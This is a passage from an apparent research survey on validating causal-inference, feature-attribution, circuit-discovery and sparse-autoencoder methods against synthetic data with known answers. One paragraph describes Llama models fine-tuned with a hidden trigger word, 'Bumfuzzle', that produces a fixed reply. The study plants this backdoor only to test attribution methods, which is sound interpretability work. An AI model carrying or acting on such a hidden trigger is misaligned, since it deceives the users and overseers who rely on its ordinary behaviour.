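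The remaining rows address two objections. The $1,794 has its own sampling error, so Advani and colleagues replaced the trainees with men from the trial's control group, who had applied for the programme but received no training. The true effect for these men is exactly zero, yet the ranks for bias were still worse than random. For the last two rows, the researchers built a population from the same data in which ignorability held. The simulations then ranked the methods by bias about as well as guessing, and both did slightly better than the bootstrap on RMSE. Hidden differences between trainees and surveyed men therefore can't be the only reason for the failure on bias.

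Advani and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why a simulation can do worse than guessing. Suppose training changes how much schooling adds to a man's earnings. A regression that assumes the same gain for everyone is then biased on the real data. But a placebo simulation contains only untrained men, so schooling affects everyone's earnings in the same way and the regression looks unbiased. Its estimates also have less random variation than those of a more flexible method, so the regression scores better in the simulation. In an artificial example of this kind, the placebo simulation picked the better of two methods only 2.3 per cent of the time, and the structured simulation only 0.2 per cent.

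This is strong evidence that a simulation fitted to real data can give misleading ranks, but it comes from one training programme and seven fairly traditional methods, which did not include BART. The 2016 competition's ranking of flexible methods above linear ones might hold up better, although the similar scores on Gentzel and colleagues' trials give little sign that it does. Panagopoulos's 2026 comparison also suggests that ranks transfer poorly from simulations to real data, though his scores for real data were noisy.

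Advani and colleagues recommend running several methods and looking at the range of estimates. The job-training data show the limits of this advice, since Imbens and Xu's estimates for the PSID men agreed with one another but had the opposite sign from the experimental estimate.

### How trial noise can hide a better method

Suppose researchers want to know which of two methods is better at estimating how many strokes a drug prevents per thousand patients. Method A has a typical error of 1 and method B has a typical error of 2. The researchers can't see these errors. They can only compare each method with a trial whose own estimate has a standard error of 2. The typical distances from the trial are

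$$\sqrt{1^2+2^2}\approx2.2\quad\text{for A},\qquad\sqrt{2^2+2^2}\approx2.8\quad\text{for B}.$$

B is twice as inaccurate as A but appears only about a quarter worse. If all the errors are independent and normally distributed, B's estimate will be closer than A's to the trial result in about 41 per cent of trials.

With enough trials the difference will show. Let $a$ and $b$ be the two methods' errors and $u$ the trial's error. The gap between their squared distances from the trial is

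$$(b-u)^2-(a-u)^2=b^2-a^2-2u(b-a).$$

The gap averages $4-1=3$ however noisy the trials are, but its variance is $34+20\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $u$. Researchers need about $4(34+20\sigma^2)/9$ trials for the average gap to reach twice its standard error.

| Error in the comparison besides the methods' own | $\sigma^2$ | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15 |
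| Trial noise with a standard error of 2 | 4 | 51 |
| The same noise, plus hidden bias of typical size 4 | 20 | 193 |

The last row adds unrecorded causes that shift both methods' estimates by the same amount in each study, upwards in some and downwards in others. RCT-DUPLICATE's 32 trials would have been too few to separate A from B even without this bias. Real methods run on the same records tend to make similar errors, which would reduce the number of trials needed, but many leading methods are also closer in accuracy than A and B, which would increase it.

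A tester who subsamples trials can avoid the hidden bias in the last row by giving the methods every variable that the selection rule uses. But the test then leaves out the unrecorded causes that concerned Hernán.

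## Testing feature attributions on data with known relevant features

To test a feature attribution method, researchers usually build a dataset in which only certain features determine the label. They train a network on it until it predicts well, then check whether the method gives those features the highest scores. The main weakness of this test is that the network may learn during training to predict the label from something else.

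### A correct attribution that scores zero

Bank Underground's *Explainability in machine learning* (2026) gives loan amount and monthly repayment as an example of naturally correlated inputs. Suppose a tester invents 1,000 loan applications and labels every large loan risky, whatever the repayment. Large loans mostly have high repayments, so the two features agree in 980 applications. A network that uses only the repayment therefore gets 98 per cent of the labels right.

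Suppose attribution method A traces the network's decision entirely to the repayment, and method B traces it entirely to the loan amount. By the tester's answer key, A scores zero and B gets full marks, even though A is correct about this network. An applicant who trusted B might ask for a smaller loan over a shorter term, keep the same high repayment and be refused again.

The answer key contains a truth about the data, namely which feature sets the label. A is right about the model, that is, about which feature the network uses. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that either can be the right target. They compare two versions of the *Shapley value*, which adds the features one at a time and averages each one's contribution over every possible order. With two features, the value for the loan amount (feature 1) is

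$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\big[v(\{1\})-v(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\})\big],$$

where $v(S)$ is the network's average output when only the features in $S$ are known. The answer depends on how the method fills in the unknown ones. Say both features have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the network's output equals the repayment, and an applicant has a value of 1 on both. The *interventional* version fills in the repayment without regard to the loan amount, so $v(\{1\})=0$ and the loan amount gets no credit. The *observational* version fills in a repayment typical for that loan amount, so $v(\{1\})=0.9$. The loan amount then gets 0.45 and the repayment 0.55, although the network ignores the loan amount.

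Using real loan records, Chen and colleagues simulated applicants resetting their highest-scoring features to the average. The predicted risk of default fell much more when they ranked features by interventional scores than by observational scores. But when they simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes, ranking by observational scores identified more of the 40, because a relevant gene could receive credit even when the model had left it out in favour of a correlated one. A tester has to decide whether attributions should identify the features the model uses or those that are relevant in the data, much as a causal inference researcher has to name an estimand.

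### How much high accuracy proves

High accuracy shows that a network uses the intended feature only if nothing else in the input could produce that accuracy. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) found that an earlier test did not meet this condition. Its designers had paired dogs and birds with distinctive backgrounds and assumed that a network would use only the background, but a network that Zhou and colleagues trained on the same data could classify accurately from either the background alone or the animal alone.

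In their own test, they took photographs of two similar bird species and assigned the labels at random, so the species no longer predicted the label. Then they altered only the images with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark or blurring part of the picture. A network that ignores the alteration would get half the labels right on average, so one with over 95 per cent accuracy must be using it.

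Of 100 networks trained this way, 70 exceeded 95 per cent accuracy. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, did best of the five attribution methods. On average, it put 69 per cent of its attribution in the altered region, where nearly all of it belonged. The region covered an average of 40 per cent of the image, so random attribution would have put about 40 per cent there. The methods also often detected a watermark's presence better than its absence. A network can use either, so the answer key covers every place where an alteration could appear, even in images that have none.

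This design shows which features the model uses without anyone having to look inside it. However, it excludes the situation that makes attribution difficult in practice, where a network could use a genuine signal, an artefact or some of both. Zhou and colleagues also tried keeping some of the original labels so that the bird stayed informative, but the correct answer then became a range. If 70 per cent of the labels are kept, a perfect network's Shapley values could give the alteration anything from 80 to 100 per cent of the credit.

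Researchers had similar trouble with *graph neural networks*, which classify graphs (sets of linked points), such as molecules. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises the pitfalls that Faber and colleagues described in 2021 in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. If a tester plants pattern A in one class and pattern B in the other, the network may detect only B and assign everything else to class A. No method should then mark pattern A, even though the answer key includes it. The network may also need only part of a pattern, in which case a method that correctly marks only that part scores lower. A method can also score well without finding what the network uses. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) reports that picking points or links at random can recover the answer key on some benchmarks.

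A model can reach perfect accuracy using a different rule from the intended one. In *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024) trained three kinds of graph network on four standard benchmarks, and the best network of each kind classified every graph correctly. In one benchmark, each graph contains either a ring of five points or a "house", a square with a triangular roof. A house has one more link than a ring, so the average number of links per point is 2.08 in every graph with a house and 2 in every graph with a ring. A network can therefore classify every graph correctly by measuring that average, without recognising either shape. Two of the other three benchmarks have a similar shortcut.

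Fontanesi and colleagues scored the same attributions against both the planted shapes and the link rule. The score is the chance that a method ranks a relevant point above an irrelevant one. They used *Integrated Gradients*, which averages the output's sensitivity to each input along a path from a blank input to the real one. Its score for one network rose from 0.78 against the planted shapes to 1.00 against the link rule, while its score for another fell from 1.00 to 0.41. A tester who had only the planted shapes to score against would have blamed the method for the 0.78.

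The argument is slightly circular, because it uses attributions to infer the rule and then scores the attributions against that rule. On two other benchmarks, Integrated Gradients also matched the link rule perfectly for a network that the researchers believed was using the planted shapes. They suggest that the method tends to mark well-connected points regardless of which features the network uses. A more direct test would be to add one link to a graph with a ring and check whether the network changes its answer.

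In May, *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) introduced an image dataset that relies on accuracy in much the same way as Zhou's. The dataset places circles, squares and triangles, each filled or empty, on crowded pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes share the same backgrounds, and the test images use new ones. A network that did not use the shape would classify about one image in six correctly, whereas the networks in the study classified about 99 per cent correctly.

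The networks must be using the shapes, but their accuracy does not show which pixels they need. A network might identify a square from one corner, and an attribution method that marked only that corner would lose points. The network might also recognise five classes and default to the sixth, which is Faber's first problem.

### Writing the rule into the network

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the weights of small networks by hand, so they don't have to guess what a network has learned. Each network has one simple behaviour and comes with matching data, like a unit test in software.

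One of these units contains conflicting features. Lee and colleagues give the example of a medical system that lowers a patient's predicted risk when their temperature is normal, unless the patient has just taken a fever-reducing drug. Suppose a normal temperature lowers the risk score by 3 and the drug cancels this, so the output is 0. The answer key adds the temperature first and then the drug, so it attributes −3 to the temperature and +3 to the drug.

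*Input × gradient* multiplies each input by the output's sensitivity to a tiny change in that input. The drug has switched off that part of the network, so tiny changes have no effect and both features get 0. Shapley values average each feature's contribution over the two possible orders of adding the features. The temperature contributes −3 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so it gets −1.5, and the drug gets +1.5.

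In another unit, one feature changes the weight of another. Say each unit of salary adds 1 to a young client's credit score and 3 to an older client's. For an older client with a salary of 2, the output is 6. This time the key accounts for age first, so salary gets all 6 and age gets nothing. Input × gradient also gives salary $3\times2=6$. Shapley values give salary 4 and age 2, which is wrong according to the key, although age clearly affects the output.

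The table shows the mean squared errors on both units, for the hand-built networks and for ordinary networks trained on the same data. DeepLIFT compares a network's internal activity on the real input with its activity on a blank one. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input.

| Method | Conflict, hand-built | Conflict, trained | Interaction, hand-built | Interaction, trained |
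|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 0.175 | 0.108 | 0.000 | 0.124 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.084 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.175 | 0.061 | 0.000 | 0.089 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| LIME (linear) | 0.179 | 0.253 | 0.099 | 0.104 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 | 0.128 | 0.131 |

On the hand-built networks, Shapley value sampling is the best of these methods at conflicts, while the three gradient-based methods score perfectly on interactions. Much of this pattern follows from the order in which each answer key adds the features. Even knowing a network's mechanism for certain does not determine how to divide the credit when two features act together. KernelSHAP estimates the same Shapley values as the sampling method, so its poor scores presumably come from approximating them less well.

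The ranking of methods changes when the networks are trained instead of built by hand. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT then match Shapley value sampling on conflicts, but they no longer score perfectly on interactions. Lee and colleagues suspect that a trained network spreads a conflict over many neurons, so the network's sensitivity seldom drops to zero everywhere. On a unit that computes a logical OR, input × gradient had an error of 3.29 on the hand-built network and 0.07 on trained ones.

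We know exactly how the hand-built networks work, but they were never trained, and their unusual structure can lower a method's score because of a weakness that matters less in ordinary networks. The trained versions are more realistic, but they made prediction errors, so they may not follow the rule in the answer key. Lee and colleagues accept that scores on hand-built networks may not represent real-world performance. *AttributionLab* (2023), an earlier fully synthetic test, similarly acknowledges that its settings may look primitive.

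Knowing the mechanism makes it easier to find faulty software. DeepLIFT had an average error of 62.9 on a unit where it should have been nearly perfect. Lee and colleagues traced this to the popular Captum library, which applied a normalisation step in the wrong place. Correcting the step reduced the error to zero.

### Measuring what a trained network uses

A tester can also train a network, remove part of an input and record how much the output changes. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, use this change as the answer key:

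$$g_j=f(x)-f(x\text{ without part }j).$$

The images are silhouettes of artificial birds made from parts such as a beak, wings and a tail. The training images include birds with missing parts, so removing a bird's wings doesn't create an unfamiliar kind of image, whereas removing them from a photograph would leave a hole unlike anything the network had seen. The answer key describes whatever the network has learned, so it does not depend on the network's accuracy. One of the classifiers, which takes as input the birds' outlines as a sequence of distances, had an *F1 score* (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of only 0.63.

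Removing one part at a time misses parts that can substitute for each other. If either the beak or the tail is enough for the network to identify a bird, removing only one of them changes nothing, so both get a score of zero in the answer key.

The meaning of "remove" also affects which method wins. For data in tables, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues lower a feature by one of 100 small steps instead of deleting it. The label is positive when

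$$0.5\sin\!\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\right)+0.25\sin\!\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\right)+0.125\sin\!\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\right)>0.6.$$

Suppose a network has learned this sum exactly. For an input with $x_1=1$, $x_2=0.5$ and $x_3=1$, the sum is about 0.80. The first curve is flat at $x_1=1$, so one step down in $x_2$ changes the sum about 45 times as much as one step down in $x_1$. But setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the sum by 0.5 and reverses the label, while setting $x_2$ to zero lowers it by only 0.18 and leaves the label unchanged.

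A one-step change is almost the same as a gradient. On these data, the plain gradient method had a similarity of 0.98 to the key, where 1 is a perfect match, while Integrated Gradients, which starts from zero, had 0.64. The gradient method scores well largely because it shares the key's definition of importance, just as the IHDP outcome equations favoured methods that subtract two curves.

Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, also measure what trained models use, but for concepts such as "square" or "red" instead of pixels. They used pictures of simple objects to fine-tune models that read both images and text, and varied how strongly each concept predicted the label. They then measured how much each concept affected a model's output and compared this with the scores from their method. The correlation was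 above 0.6 for six of eight pairs of concepts, but the method failed on the two pairs that concerned position in the image.

In a further test with 60 fine-tuned models, one concept was associated with a negative label in the training data but with a positive label in the images used for the audit. The new method, which uses the model's internal activity, got the direction of the concept's effect right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for a baseline that only correlated concepts with outputs. The inventors designed this shift to expose the baseline's weakness, so 18 per cent is not its typical performance. Both approaches had worked well without the shift. When the training data and the audit data have the same correlations, a method that only detects correlations in the data can appear to describe the model.

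### Whether the rankings hold

LIME's results in the tests by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues show how much a method's rank can depend on the data and the score. *Similarity* measures the overlap between two sets of importance scores, and the ranking score (AUC) measures how well a method separates important locations from random ones.

| Data and score | Best method | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Bird silhouettes, similarity | DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, 0.38 | 0.29, last of six |
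| Bird silhouettes, AUC | LIME, 0.93 | First of six |
| Outlines as sequences, similarity | RISE, 0.52 | 0.44, second of five |
| Tables, similarity | Gradient, 0.98 | 0.56, last of six |

The first two rows are scores for the same attributions. LIME first divided each image into regions, which separated the bird from the background and helped its AUC. It was much worse at dividing the credit among the bird's parts. The similarity scores on silhouettes varied so much between images that the order in the first row means little, but the gradient method's AUC was 0.50, no better than chance. RISE, which hides random parts of the input, scored highest on the sequences but ranked in the middle on silhouettes.

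Lee and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of a small Llama language model to give a fixed reply whenever a prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle", and five attribution methods ranked in the same order on both. Deleting each word in turn did best, but it scored 0.08 on one version and 1.00 on the other, which was trained more strongly to respond to the trigger. The two versions are also too similar to show that the order would hold for other models or triggers.

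None of these studies compares a ranking on synthetic data with one on natural data where the true attributions are known. Domeniconi and colleagues ran ten methods on 1,000 ordinary photographs, but used a substitute score called ARCC, which combines how much the network's confidence depends on the marked pixels with how compact and self-consistent the marking is. DeepLIFT scored highest on one network, VGG11 (0.54), and lowest on another, Swin-Tiny (0.07). Changing the network can therefore reorder the methods on the same photographs, at least by this score. They had picked ARCC because it agreed best with the known answers on their shapes and about as well as any rival on artificial birds. Nobody can check whether it agrees as well with the true attributions on photographs.

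## Testing circuits and learned features on networks with known internals

A circuit is a claim about the steps a network takes between input and output, whereas a feature attribution only has to identify which parts of the input mattered. To check whether a circuit is correct, testers therefore need a network whose steps they already know. Researchers have made such networks by converting a program directly into weights, and by training a network under constraints that force it to follow a chosen circuit.

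### A program compiled into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into a *transformer*, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each *token*, or piece of text, and each layer in turn reads from these lists and adds to them. *Attention heads* move information between tokens, while *MLP layers* work on each token separately.

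The main example is a program that calculates, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. It first marks each token as an x or not, then averages the marks up to that position.

| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it an x? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The compiler turns the marking step into an MLP layer and the averaging step into an attention head. The finished network uses 14 numbers per token, of which twelve encode the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction. Its fixed layout also requires an idle attention layer before these two steps and an idle MLP layer after them. The correct circuit therefore runs from the token through the first MLP layer and the second attention layer to the output. If a method includes either idle layer in the circuit, the tester can see that the result is wrong.

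Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones. The compiler gives every variable its own directions in the activation vector, and most of the weights are zero. Researchers think trained networks use *superposition*, storing more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. A method that examines one dimension at a time would find a variable immediately in a compiled network but could still fail on a trained one.

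Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by compressing the lists into fewer dimensions. They trained only the compression matrix and penalised any change in the layers' outputs. A compressed network for sorting numbers still got nearly every answer right, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the originals, where 1 means the same direction. It seemed to store each token's target position as a single number, while the compiled network had used a separate dimension for each possible position. The program therefore no longer described exactly how the network worked. Lindner and colleagues advise treating tests on compiled networks as a minimum bar.

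### Training a network to follow a circuit

For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 small transformers to follow known circuits. Of these, 85 are based on compiled programs and one is based on a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers had proposed for a language task.

The training relies on swaps. Suppose the network reads "xacx", but the researchers replace the activity of one component with its activity on "caxa". If that component is supposed to hold the marks, the program would now average 0, 0, 1 and 0, so the network's last output must be 1/4. If the component is outside the circuit, the swap must make no difference and the output must stay at 1/2. The training loss for an input $b$ and a second input $s$ has a term for each requirement:

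$$\underbrace{\ell\big(N(b),\,y_b\big)}_{\text{right answers}}+\underbrace{\ell\big(N_{V\leftarrow s}(b),\,P_{V\leftarrow s}(b)\big)}_{\text{swaps inside the circuit}}+w\,\underbrace{\ell\big(N_{U\leftarrow s}(b),\,y_b\big)}_{\text{swaps outside it}}.$$

Here $N$ is the network, $P$ is the program, $y_b$ is the right answer, $V$ is a component in the circuit, $U$ is one outside it, $w$ is a weight and $\ell$ measures the mismatch. An earlier training method lacked the last term, and Gupta and colleagues found that components outside the circuit still affected the output of networks trained that way. They trained the 16 program-based networks in their main comparison until each passed every swap test on held-out inputs.

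The results were less clear when the researchers disabled components in other ways. When they replaced a component's activity with its average, only the components in the circuit mattered. When they set the activity to zero, some components outside the circuit mattered too. They note that zeroing is widely considered unreliable, but accept that the circuits may not be entirely accurate.

Gupta and colleagues give two arguments that their networks are realistic. In a layer they examined, the weights were distributed much more like those of an ordinarily trained network than the compiled weights were. They also ran ACDC, a method that finds circuits by intervening on connections, and disabled everything it rejected. As they varied its threshold, their networks' accuracy followed that of ordinary networks more closely than compiled networks' accuracy did. Both arguments show that these networks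 are more realistic than compiled ones, which is a low standard, but neither shows that ordinary training would assign each step to its own component.

ACDC found the known circuits significantly better than Subnetwork Probing, which learns a mask over the network's components. An earlier comparison had found no clear difference between the two, but it used only a few tasks and relied partly on circuits that people had worked out by hand. ACDC's lead may come partly from how the InterpBench networks were made. They have unusually small gradients, possibly because of their strict training, and Subnetwork Probing depends on gradients. ACDC depends on interventions, the same kind of operation that defined the circuits during training. Similarly, the hidden conversion of counts into binary variables helped tree-based methods in the 2016 competition. The way the networks were made can't fully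 explain ACDC's lead, however, because one gradient-based method did about as well.

Each network also performs only one small task, while a language model performs many at once. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on such simple networks will not give faithful results on large ones. Their argument, like the 2016 organisers' argument about failure under ideal conditions, depends on the test being easier in every respect that matters to the method.

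### A benchmark with one known circuit

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), gives a reason to doubt that assumption. Its circuit track tests methods for finding which connections, or *edges*, in a network produce its behaviour on four kinds of task. These are arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions, school science questions, and completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" (the answer is "Mary"). The track uses four language models, ranging from GPT-2 Small, with 117 million parameters, to Llama-3.1, with 8 billion.

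Nobody knows the true circuits in these models, so the benchmark scores how well a proposed circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. The tester leaves the circuit's edges alone and swaps in activity from an altered sentence everywhere else. Let $m$ be how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the one that would suit the altered sentence. The *faithfulness* of a circuit $C$ is

$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)},$$

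where $N$ is the whole network and $\varnothing$ is the network with everything swapped. Suppose $m$ is 4 for the whole network and −4 with everything swapped. A circuit that gives 2 has a faithfulness of $6/8=0.75$. A circuit that gives 5 has a faithfulness of 1.125, because it leaves out components that work against the right answer.

A method proposes circuits $C_k$ of several sizes, where $k$ is the largest share of edges allowed. The benchmark combines their faithfulness into two scores:

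$$\text{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk,\qquad \text{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

CPR, the *circuit performance ratio*, is higher for circuits that do the task well, including those that do it better than the whole network. CMD, the *circuit-model distance*, is 0 when the circuits match the network exactly. The tester estimates both areas from circuits of ten sizes, between 0.1 and 100 per cent of the network's edges.

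These formulas give little weight to small circuits, although the benchmark is meant to favour concise ones. If a method's circuits had a faithfulness of 0 below 10 per cent of the edges and 1 from there on, its CMD would be only about 0.075. Even a method whose circuits still have a faithfulness of 0 at 50 per cent of the edges gets a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75, because the whole network always has a faithfulness of 1. Randomly chosen edges get exactly these scores on GPT-2.

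Only one network in this track has a known circuit. Mueller and colleagues used the InterpBench procedure to train it on the task with the names. They scored methods on this network by the AUC of their edge rankings. The table compares these scores with CMD scores on the same task in two ordinary language models.

| Method | Known circuit, AUC (higher is better) | GPT-2, CMD (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5, CMD (lower is better) |
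|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Edge attribution patching (EAP) | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP with average activity | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

*Exact edge patching* swaps the activity on one edge at a time and measures the effect. EAP uses gradients to estimate the same effects quickly, and the EAP-IG versions improve the estimates with the averaging used in Integrated Gradients. *Information flow routes* uses no swaps and picks out edges where one component's output closely resembles the next component's input.

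Exact edge patching did worse than chance on the known circuit but reproduced GPT-2's behaviour better than any other method. Mueller and colleagues suggest that its poor results may come from using fewer examples, because it is slow, or from testing edges one at a time when their effects depend on one another. A researcher who screened methods on the known circuit would have discarded the one that did best on GPT-2.

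The published scores allow a rough check on whether methods rank similarly on the known circuit and on language models. Ten methods have scores in all three columns, which gives 45 pairs. Between the known circuit and GPT-2, 19 pairs were in the same order, 19 were in the opposite order and 7 were tied. Between the known circuit and Qwen-2.5, 32 were in the same order, 12 were in the opposite order and one was tied. The ranking on the known circuit was therefore no guide to the ranking on GPT-2 and a moderate guide to the one on Qwen-2.5. The comparison covers only one artificial network, and the scores measure different things. A circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour without containing the edges the model uses, and nobody can check whether this happens on GPT-2.

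The behaviour scores also favour methods that share the benchmark's definition of removing an edge. Mueller and colleagues expected methods that swap in activity from altered sentences to do best, because the scoring uses the same swaps. With these swaps instead of average activity, EAP did far better on GPT-2 but slightly worse on the known circuit. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) argued that researchers should look beyond overlap with a known circuit, and introduced EAP-IG to find more faithful circuits. Its strong CMD results show that it achieves that aim, but a faithful circuit may not be the true one.

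### The 2025 shared task

The nearest equivalent to the causal inference competitions is a contest built on this benchmark. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report that three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track and one team entered two in the benchmark's other track. Entrants developed their methods on public examples and uploaded circuits, which the organisers scored on private examples. For the task with the names, the private sentences used new names and objects. The private test used the same language models, so it could not show whether a method worked only on those models.

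One team averaged each edge's scores from four existing circuit methods. This gave the best CPR on GPT-2, 2.43 compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG-inputs, a strong existing method, but the team has results for only 3 of the 11 pairings of model and task. Another team's method, which scores whole paths through the network, had a CMD of 0.02 on GPT-2 and 0.57 on Qwen-2.5 for the same task. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner, since the best method depended on the score. No entrant has a published score on the network with the known circuit, so the contest gives no direct evidence that any of the new methods finds true circuits more often.

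The third team (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*) kept the existing edge scores but changed how the circuit is assembled from them. They used an optimiser to find the set of edges with the highest total score, whereas the usual procedure adds the best available edge at each step. They also required a minimum share of edges that help the right answer, and tuned that minimum for each model and task. On the public test, CMD for the task with the names improved from 0.0308 to 0.0294 on GPT-2 but worsened from 0.0658 to 0.0760 on Gemma-2. The optimiser achieved much higher total scores than the usual procedure, but the circuits were hardly more faithful, which suggests that the edge scores themselves are inaccurate.

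Arad and Belinkov belonged to this team and also helped organise the contest. The 2016 organisers had barred themselves from entering their own contest. Scoring on private examples removes part of an organiser's advantage, but not the benefit of having helped design the benchmark.

The other track is about finding where a model holds a particular variable. For addition, the tester supposes that the model carries the one, as people do on paper. In 17 + 25 the carry is 1. If the tester swaps in the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, a model that works this way should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of swaps that produce the expected answer.

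This is only a hypothesis about the model, though it looks like a known answer. No method did well on the carry, and Mueller and colleagues accept that the models may not have such a variable. *Distributed alignment search* did best overall, which they expected because its training directly maximises the score. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the individual numbers in the model's activity, even when the same procedure selected the relevant features and numbers.

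Both contest entries in this track made distributed alignment search more flexible. On Llama-3.1, they raised the average score for locating the variable for a city's country from 58 to 70 per cent. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods may learn the variable themselves instead of finding it in the model. The score cannot be used to tell which happened, so the test needs a control in which the variable is known to be absent.

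### Sparse autoencoders on invented activity

To test a sparse autoencoder against known features, researchers usually skip the network and invent its activity. They choose a direction $d_i$ for each feature, decide at random how strongly each one is active, and add them up:

$$x=\sum_i c_i d_i+b,$$

where most of the strengths $c_i$ are zero and $b$ is a constant. The autoencoder receives many such $x$ and has to recover the directions.

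In these tests, the method often starts with part of the answer. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses 100 features in 50 dimensions, with 5 active at a time. By default, its autoencoder also has 100 features and keeps the 5 strongest, but a researcher studying a real network would not know how many features it has or how many are active at a time.

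Even with this help, a method can fail. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested autoencoders on synthetic data with 3,200 true features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. The autoencoders had the same number of features and the same average number active. Three common types accounted for 67 to 73 per cent of the variance in the activity but recovered almost none of the true features. A fourth type, TopK, recovered nearly all of them in one of the two versions of the data. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activity fairly well from the wrong features, just as a causal method can predict recorded outcomes well and still get the effects wrong.

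In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger and less idealized generator. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, some common and some rare. Some tend to occur together, and others form a hierarchy, as when "dog" can be active only if "animal" is. The autoencoders have room for only 4,096 features, because a real network probably has more features than any autoencoder can hold.

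Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treated each learned feature as a detector for the true feature it matched best. The best type of autoencoder, *Matryoshka*, had an F1 score of about 0.88. Simple linear classifiers trained on the true labels averaged 0.974, so the activity contained most of the information needed to detect the features. The generator makes every feature a straight direction, which is how all the autoencoders represent features, so their errors here can't be due to features with a more complicated shape.

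Matryoshka autoencoders also have an advantage when features form a hierarchy. They must reconstruct the activity from small parts of their dictionary as well as from the whole, which encourages them to learn general features before specific ones. But they kept their lead when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the depth of the hierarchy and the strength of the correlations, so their success does not depend on one setting.

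Several results match those on real language models. Matryoshka autoencoders find good features but reconstruct activity poorly, while matching pursuit autoencoders, which pick features one after another, reconstruct activity well but find poor features. Two popular types, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, perform almost equally. These matches are encouraging evidence that results transfer to real models, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared broad patterns that researchers already knew about, not complete rankings. Matryoshka was also among the types that recovered almost nothing in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. Both generators use linear features, so sharing that assumption does not guarantee similar results. The activity in *Sanity Checks* was more crowded, with 32 features per dimension instead of 21, which may explain part of the difference.

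When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso crowded the features in their synthetic data into fewer dimensions, matching pursuit reconstructed the activity better but matched fewer of the true features. On a real network, where the true features are unknown, a researcher would have seen only the better reconstruction.

### Checking the tests used on real models

Researchers usually use SAEBench, a suite of indirect tests, to compare sparse autoencoders on real language models. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) used the synthetic generator to check whether three of these tests reward autoencoders that find the true features. He had helped build both SAEBench and the generator.

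- *Sparse probing* measures how well a few learned features predict a concept, such as the language of a text.
- *Spurious correlation removal* starts with a biased classifier, for instance one trained on examples in which every doctor is male. The tester disables the features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
- *Targeted probe perturbation* disables the features that matter most for recognising one class, such as a profession, and checks that classifiers for the other classes still work.

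Chanin made versions of these tests for the invented features and ran them on 35 autoencoders. The table gives the rank correlation between each test's score and how closely the learned directions matched the true ones. A good test would have a correlation near 1.

| Test | Few features used or disabled | More | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4 or 16 features) | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
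| Targeted probe perturbation (10, 100 or 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Spurious correlation removal (10, 100 or 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

The sparse probing row is for concepts that combine features inside and outside the autoencoder's expected range. Chanin also built a perfect autoencoder from the true features. It ranked below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders on spurious correlation removal, even with only 10 features disabled. When he varied the generator, this test's correlation with the true features ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, so a researcher who had validated the test on one favourable version would have thought it excellent.

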